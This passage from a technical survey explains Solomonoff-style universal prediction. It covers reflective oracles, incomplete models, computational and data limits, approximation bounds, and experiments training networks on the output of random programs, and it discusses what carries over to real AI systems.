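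$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^{\,2}\Big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\big(K(l,u)+C\big)\ln 2,$$

where K(l, u) is the length of the shortest program that computes both bounds, and the constant C does not depend on them. The source need not be computable, even with the oracle. The limit has the same form as Solomonoff's, with the length of the rule in place of the length of the source.

The proof *projects* each forecast onto the interval:

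1. A rival predictor uses ξ_O's forecast when it respects the bounds, and otherwise uses the nearest bound. The rival is computable from ξ_O's forecasts and the bounds, so ξ_O's regret against it is at most K(l, u) + C bits.
2. If ξ_O's forecast lies outside the interval and the true probability lies inside, moving to the nearest bound lowers the expected loss. The reduction is at least the divergence between the rival's forecast and ξ_O's.
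3. By Pinsker's inequality, this divergence is at least 2dₜ². Adding up the reductions over all bits gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the bounds are 0.6 and 0.8, ξ_O forecasts 0.5, and the true probability is 0.7. The rival forecasts 0.6, which lowers the expected loss by about 0.061 nats. The divergence between the two forecasts is about 0.0201 nats, just above 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. ξ_O can make only a limited number of such errors before it exceeds its regret bound.

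When the two bounds are equal, the rule gives an exact probability. For instance, each even bit might copy its predecessor with probability 0.9. Kusum shows that ξ_O's forecasts for such bits approach the correct probabilities with probability 1, provided the rule applies infinitely often. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had asked whether M, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1, can learn random rules of this kind, and Kusum's proof does not settle that question.

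Their theorem for deterministic rules is stronger than Kusum's in one respect, because Kusum's rules must predict or abstain on every possible string, not only on prefixes of the actual sequence.

Kusum also extends the theorem to rules about the next m bits together, such as "at least one of the next eight bits is a 1 with probability 0.9 or more". The bound is then roughly m times as large, because the proof uses a separate rival for each of the m ways to divide the sequence into blocks.

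Comparing ξ_O with rivals also shows that it has a form of calibration on every sequence. Suppose forecasts in some range, such as 0.6 to 0.7, are weighted, with less weight near the edges. If the total weight grows without limit, the difference between the weighted frequency of 1s and the weighted average forecast tends to zero. If ξ_O's forecasts in this range stayed too low on average, a rival that raised them slightly would gain an unlimited advantage over ξ_O.

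Oakes's argument that no forecaster is calibrated on every sequence is consistent with this. In his example, a forecast of 0.501 makes the probability of rain 0.499. A forecaster can therefore pass the weighted test with forecasts that approach one half from above, even though repeating any single forecast forever would not match the frequency of rain.

### Incomplete models

The sources that respect a pair of bounds form an incomplete model, because the bounds leave part of the data unspecified. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents such a model as a convex set of measures, so any mixture of two members is also a member. The copying rule corresponds to the set of all measures under which each even bit copies the bit before it, so no prior over the odd bits is needed.

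Kosoy constructs a forecaster for any countable collection of incomplete models that meets certain conditions. The distance between its forecasts and each model in the collection that is true of the source tends to 0. This convergence is weaker than Blackwell and Dubins's merging of opinions, because the forecaster does not have to match a model on every event about the infinite future.

Kosoy's theorem covers more kinds of models than Kusum's, but it applies to a purpose-built forecaster. Kusum proves that the reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor converges and bounds its total error by the length of the rule, but her models can only limit the probabilities of the next bit or the next few bits.

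### Which oracle?

There are many reflective oracles, and they can lead to different behaviour. Suppose two drivers each choose the left or right side of the road and do well only if they choose the same side. It is an equilibrium for both to choose left, for both to choose right, or for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. Fallenstein and colleagues show that each equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. If one driver's oracle selects left and the other's selects right, they will crash even though each correctly follows her own oracle.

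The equilibrium theorems therefore assume that all players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is critical and hard to justify. They suggest that the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It is also easier to defend for an agent that uses an oracle only for its own beliefs, because the convergence results hold for any true environment in the class, even one that never consults an oracle.

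The choice of oracle also affects which measures the predictor can learn. If a program never outputs anything, the definition allows the oracle to complete it in any way. One oracle might complete it as a fair coin, and another might use it to store the answers to the halting problem. Every measure is therefore in the class of some reflective oracle. Every oracle's class contains all computable measures, but Wyeth and colleagues do not know whether any other measure belongs to all of these classes.

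Limit computability does not fully solve the problem of sharing an oracle. Two players could agree to run the same search program for as long as their computing resources allowed. If they stopped at different times, they might still hold conflicting answers, and neither could calculate how much longer the search would have to run before its answers stopped changing.

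## What carries over to real AI systems

No AI system can run M. Real predictors have limited time and data, and people often react to their predictions. Each of these conditions weakens the earlier theorems in a different way, and limited time does so even for very simple sources.

### Computing time

Encryption software gets long streams of random-looking bits from a *pseudorandom generator*, a fast program that expands a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. If the seed has 256 bits, M's total loss is at most 256 bits plus a constant, however long the stream is, because a program that contains the generator and the seed can print the whole stream. A forecaster who gives each bit probability one half loses a million bits on the first million.

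This advantage doesn't depend on M being uncomputable. There are only 2²⁵⁶ seeds, so an equal mixture of all possible streams is a computable measure, and it too loses at most 256 bits. But calculating its predictions directly requires running the generator on about 10⁷⁷ seeds. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ seeds per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years.

Cryptographers assume that if someone picks a pseudorandom generator's seed at random and keeps it secret, no feasible program can tell the output stream from coin tosses noticeably better than by guessing. A program that predicted the stream's next bit correctly 51% of the time would violate this assumption, because it would be right only 50% of the time on real coin tosses, and counting its successes over 100,000 bits would reveal the difference. If the assumption holds, every feasible predictor has an average total log loss of almost a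 million bits on the first million bits of the stream.

The assumption is standard but unproven. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Learning with Simulators* that if *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse) exist, some processes that are quick to run cannot be learned efficiently.

Putnam's argument constructs a different sequence for each computable predictor, one that the predictor fails to learn. A single pseudorandom generator, simple enough to run on a phone, produces output that no feasible predictor can predict. This is consistent with the Blums' theorem that one program can learn every sequence computable within a fixed time limit, because the theorem doesn't limit the learner's own running time.

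One response is to build computing time into the prior. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *speed prior* in 2002, and a later version by Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter gives a string x the probability

$$S(x)=\sum_p \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum runs over the programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. Doubling a program's running time therefore reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length.

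The speed prior still predicts the pseudorandom stream well. If the generator takes ten steps per bit, the first million bits take ten million steps, which adds only about 23 bits to the bound on total loss. So if the cryptographic assumption holds, nobody can calculate the speed prior's predictions quickly either, even though the prior penalises slow hypotheses.

A usable predictor has to limit the whole calculation, for example by mixing only predictors whose programs have at most 30 bits and stopping each after a million steps per forecast. With weights based on program length, this mixture falls at most 30 bits behind any member, but it may have to run up to about a billion programs. Putnam's argument still applies to the mixture. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the predictor that beats it needs only about the same computing time, and that adding many such predictors to the mixture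 makes it much slower.

A sequence has *resource-bounded randomness* if no gambler who calculates her bets within a given time limit can win an unlimited amount. A stream from a fixed seed fails even this test if the time limit is long enough to run the generator, because one of the permitted gamblers has the seed written into her program. Cryptographers avoid this by choosing the seed at random after the gambler has fixed her program. Pseudorandomness is therefore a property of the whole collection of streams, not of a single sequence as Martin-Löf randomness is.

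Compression and betting are equivalent by the Levin–Schnorr theorem, but not under time limits. The *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. A million bits of the stream are highly compressible by this measure, since a short, fast program containing the seed prints them. Yet a feasible gambler without the seed cannot expect to profit from them, because the gambler has to find such a program, while compressibility requires only that one exists.

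Levin's *universal search* looks for such programs by running all programs in parallel and giving shorter ones more time. If an ℓ-bit program solves a problem, the search takes at most about 2^ℓ times as long as that program, or about 10³⁰ times as long for 100 bits. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) treats this factor as too large in practice and proposes reducing it by learning from other tasks. This can work when new tasks resemble old ones, but it doesn't help find a fresh random seed, which has nothing in common with earlier seeds.

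### Finite data

Theorems about infinite sequences do not limit the errors in any particular stretch of data. With an unlucky choice of universal machine, M may predict the first trillion bits badly, and Solomonoff's theorem still holds.

The regret bound applies to finite strings, but it can be too weak to be useful. Giving every bit a probability of one half loses n bits on n bits of data, so a guarantee that M loses at most K(μ) bits more than the source μ is worthless if K(μ) exceeds n. Suppose it takes ten million bits to describe how a particular author writes. A letter of 10,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has only 80,000 bits, so the bound doesn't guarantee that M will predict it any better than chance.

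M may still predict the letter well, because it also competes with hypotheses that are simpler than the truth. For every string x,

$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;\min_\nu\big[K(\nu)-\log_2\nu(x)\big].$$

Suppose the true source takes a million bits to describe and loses 0.5 bits per bit of data, while a cruder model takes 1,000 bits to describe and loses 0.6. On 5,000 bits of data, the crude model limits M's loss to 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000 bits, compared with 5,000 for guessing. The bound from the true source is over a million bits, and it becomes the lower of the two only after about ten million bits of data. Until then, the better bound comes from the crude model, even though M will eventually give that model almost no weight.

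Earlier data can shorten these descriptions, as in the vantage-point theorem. A system that has read much of the author's work may need only a few bits to identify the style.

### What approximation costs

Different universal machines give different predictors, but defenders of universal induction answer that the predictions converge as data accumulate. They also answer that programs can approximate M, even though it is uncomputable. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Sven Neth, who argued in 2023 that these answers undercut each other, because two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

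Let A be a computable approximation of M. By Putnam's argument, there is a computable sequence on which A never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. Another approximation, B, may include the program for this sequence among its hypotheses, in which case the probability it gives the correct bit approaches 1. Their predictions then never converge, even though both approximate M and receive the same data.

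One could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Their predictions would merge, but A gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero, so all the others would too. Accepting only these approximations therefore assumes more about the world than that it is computable. Alternatively, one could treat M as the system's real prior and the approximation as only a tool for reporting it. But if a machine always acts on the approximation, it isn't obvious that M is its prior.

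The dilemma is a bigger problem for convergence than for regret bounds. An approximation that exactly mixes a finite list of predictors still has bounded regret against each of them on every sequence, but it loses any guarantee for sources that none of them predicts well.

A trained network doesn't calculate even a finite mixture exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much this can matter. Let ξ be a mixture in which the source μ has weight w. Suppose that on sequences drawn from ξ, a network's expected total log loss is at most η bits higher than ξ's. On data from μ, the network's total expected squared error, summed over both possible next bits, is then at most

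$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The factor in front of the brackets is about 1.1. The first term in the brackets resembles Solomonoff's bound, and the second comes from the approximation. The table compares the bounds when η is 0.01 bits.

| Weight of the source | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 6.9 | 22 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 13.9 | about 11,500 |
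| 2⁻³⁰ | 20.8 | about 12 million |

Li and Teng also prove that errors of this size can occur. Suppose a source always begins with a string to which ξ gives probability 2⁻³⁰. If a network predicted one half for each of the ten million bits after that string, its average loss on sequences from ξ would rise by at most 0.01 bits, because those sequences almost never begin with the string. On data from this source, the network would do no better than chance for all ten million bits.

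The extra error, averaged over all sources according to their weights, is only of the order of η. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks overall but fail badly on rare tasks. If the mix of tasks changes after training but no task becomes more than C times as common, their bound on the average error is of the order of log C + Cη. This supports adding artificial training data for tasks that are important but rare.

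The theorem requires η to limit the extra loss over the whole sequence. A network that loses 0.01 bits more than ξ on every symbol is 10 bits behind after 1,000 symbols, and its total extra loss grows without limit. The explanation of benchmark results is plausible, but Li and Teng do not measure η or the weights for any real language model.

### Networks trained on the output of random programs

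In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to predict like M. They generated random programs, ran them on a universal machine, and trained networks to predict each symbol of the output from the earlier ones. After training, a network's parameters stay fixed, but it can still adapt to a new sequence because its predictions depend on the symbols it has seen.

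A real experiment cannot use all programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limited program length, the number of steps and output length. This gives a computable version of M. They prove that the training data determine this version as the number of samples grows. A network would then converge to it if the network could represent the right predictions and training could find them, but they call these assumptions unrealistic. They also sampled programs unevenly, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. The unbounded predictor remains universal under this uneven sampling, as in Sterkenburg's 2017 theorem.

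The experiments included several sizes of LSTM, which carries a fixed-size memory along the sequence, and of transformer, which can look back at earlier symbols directly. The networks learned from the output of random programs and from simpler sources, including Markov sources in which the number of earlier bits that affect the next bit varies from place to place. For these Markov sources, an efficient algorithm called *context tree weighting* calculates the exact Bayesian mixture. Across 6,000 test sequences of 256 bits, larger networks did better, and the largest LSTM and transformer matched this optimal predictor. The LSTMs also coped with sequences four times as long.

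Large transformers trained on the output of random programs also did well on other tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned reusable patterns. The match with an optimal predictor is stronger evidence, but it concerns only Markov sources. Nobody can make the same comparison with M, because its predictions are not computable.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe later work along these lines. In 2026, Aditya Cowsik and colleagues let the generator of random programs evolve together with the network. That year, Peter Shaw and colleagues also trained a network to approximate the *minimum description length* principle, which favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

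*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal version of such training. The learner is also uncertain which universal machine produces the data, so it keeps a prior over the possible machines. This learner is as incomputable as M, and the paper acknowledges that its suggestions may be equally impractical.

Other studies test whether networks are biased toward simple functions before any training. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment in which Chris Mingard and colleagues randomly set the parameters of networks that compute yes-or-no functions of a few bits, then recorded which functions resulted. Simple functions were much more common, and a function's frequency roughly followed 2 to the power of minus its complexity. Mingard's team estimated complexity with the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

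Ebtekar and colleagues also cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that, in a wide network, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible parameter settings. A random search therefore tends to find these functions. But a narrow network is not quite the same as a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether this bias extends to all short programs, and what it means for the methods people use to train networks in practice.

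They also warn against attributing good generalisation entirely to the training data. By the no-free-lunch argument, a network that fits its training data perfectly could still do anything on new inputs, even if the data came from M. If such networks generalise well, the reason must be partly the design of the network or the training method.

There is preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate universal induction. Much of it comes from experiments on small networks and from proofs about simplified ones. This evidence makes a general bias toward simplicity plausible, but it doesn't establish how closely any deployed model approximates the universal prior M.

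### Whether the theory guides practice

Sterkenburg doubts that describing networks as approximations of M tells us much. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine and limit program length and running time so that, within those limits, the machine runs only that method. The method then counts as an approximation of that machine's M. Since this holds for good and bad methods alike, the description cannot explain why some methods work.

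He finds the practical advice equally weak, because Solomonoff's theorem gives no reason to prefer a particular universal machine or a particular way of approximating M. He thinks the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to ask what assumptions a particular learning method makes and which data suit those assumptions.

On this view, Mingard and colleagues' finding is interesting because it identifies a specific bias toward functions that are simple as measured by a certain compression algorithm. Calling this bias an approximation of "the" universal prior doesn't explain why it suits real data.

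This criticism applies only partly to the experiments of Grau-Moya and colleagues, who fixed the sources in advance and compared the networks with a known optimal predictor, so the networks could have failed. But the successful comparison confirmed that networks can learn a particular computable mixture, and that result does not require the theory of M, although the theory suggested the experiment.

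Ebtekar and colleagues accept part of the objection, since they also ask what simplicity is relative to. Measuring simplicity from an information vantage point makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, but it doesn't determine which approximation to use when computing time is limited, because their theorem assumes an ideal predictor with unlimited time.

### Changing sources, reacting users and chosen questions

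M can learn from a source that changes over time. Suppose the rule for the data changes at random about once every hundred bits, and a program can describe how the new rules are chosen. The whole process is then a computable measure. M learns that changes happen and how often, but it still has to detect each one from the data. Over a million bits there are about 10,000 changes, and recording when they happen takes about 81,000 bits. M's log loss may therefore exceed that of a forecaster who is told of every change by about 0.08 bits per bit of data, for as long as the changes continue. This doesn't include the extra loss from learning the new rules.

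A deployed network with fixed parameters can adapt only through its current input. Li and Teng's theorem about changing tasks covers tasks that become more common after training. If a task had no weight in the training mixture, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Users who react to a system are a harder problem. Suppose a spam filter blocks any message it judges more likely than not to be spam. A sender who has a copy of the filter, or permission to query it, can play the part of Putnam's adversary by rewording an advertisement until it gets through. Retraining the filter on the new messages may help for a while, but the sender can test the new version too.

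Other AI models can react in the same way. The earlier theorems about agents that predict each other assume a shared reflective oracle, which no real system has. A system that acts on its predictions may also get no chance to learn from a mistake that leads into a trap.

In many uses of AI, people choose the questions and only the answers follow a rule. There may be no simple measure that describes what users ask, but the correct answer to an arithmetic question doesn't depend on who asks it. The rescaled M and the reflective predictor can learn such partial rules, but neither is computable. The results of Voitovych and colleagues come closer to practice. In their setting, a learner predicts a yes-or-no answer to each input in a series, then sees the correct answer before the next input. A fixed rule determines the answers, but the inputs may depend on one another in complicated ways.

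The *VC dimension* of a class of rules measures its richness. It is the largest number of inputs for which every possible pattern of answers matches some rule in the class. For rules of the form "answer yes if the number is at least θ", the dimension is 1, yet some sequences of inputs make even these rules impossible to learn. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 and has random binary digits, and each input is the midpoint of the interval in which θ may still lie. Each answer then reveals exactly one new digit of θ, so the learner is wrong half the time.

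Choosing these inputs requires knowledge of θ, so a short program cannot do it for long. Voitovych and colleagues use this kind of limit to prove that a single algorithm learns every rule in a class of fixed VC dimension if an unknown process with a known time limit generates the inputs. The share of mistakes tends to zero at a rate that depends on the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of the process. The algorithm draws sample sequences from a universal simulator, a time-limited relative of M that imitates all such processes at once.

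The guarantee is very weak for realistic amounts of data. Let D be the divergence between the true process and the simulator, which measures how badly the simulator fits. If the learner draws T² samples for T inputs, the main term in the bound on the share of mistakes is about D/log T, ignoring constants. For a divergence of 100 bits, this term falls below 1 only when T exceeds 2¹⁰⁰. Voitovych and colleagues prove that learners that can draw only complete sequences cannot do much better in general.

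Learners do far better with a simulator that can continue a given series of inputs, as a language model continues a text. The number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class is then at most about

$$\sqrt{d\,T\,(1+D)},$$

where d is the VC dimension. For d = 10, D = 100 and a million inputs, this is about 32,000, or 3%, again leaving aside constants. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient program can continue sequences in this way for the universal simulator. The pseudorandom stream shows why. Anyone can produce a complete stream by picking a seed, but continuing someone else's stream requires finding theirs. The better bound is therefore available only for more specific kinds of processes, for which someone has a good simulator that can continue a sequence.

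Both results assume that the process fixes all the inputs before the learner makes its first prediction, so they do not cover a user who rephrases a question after getting a wrong answer. They also assume that the learner receives the correct answer after every prediction, whereas a deployed system often gets no feedback on whether its answer was right.
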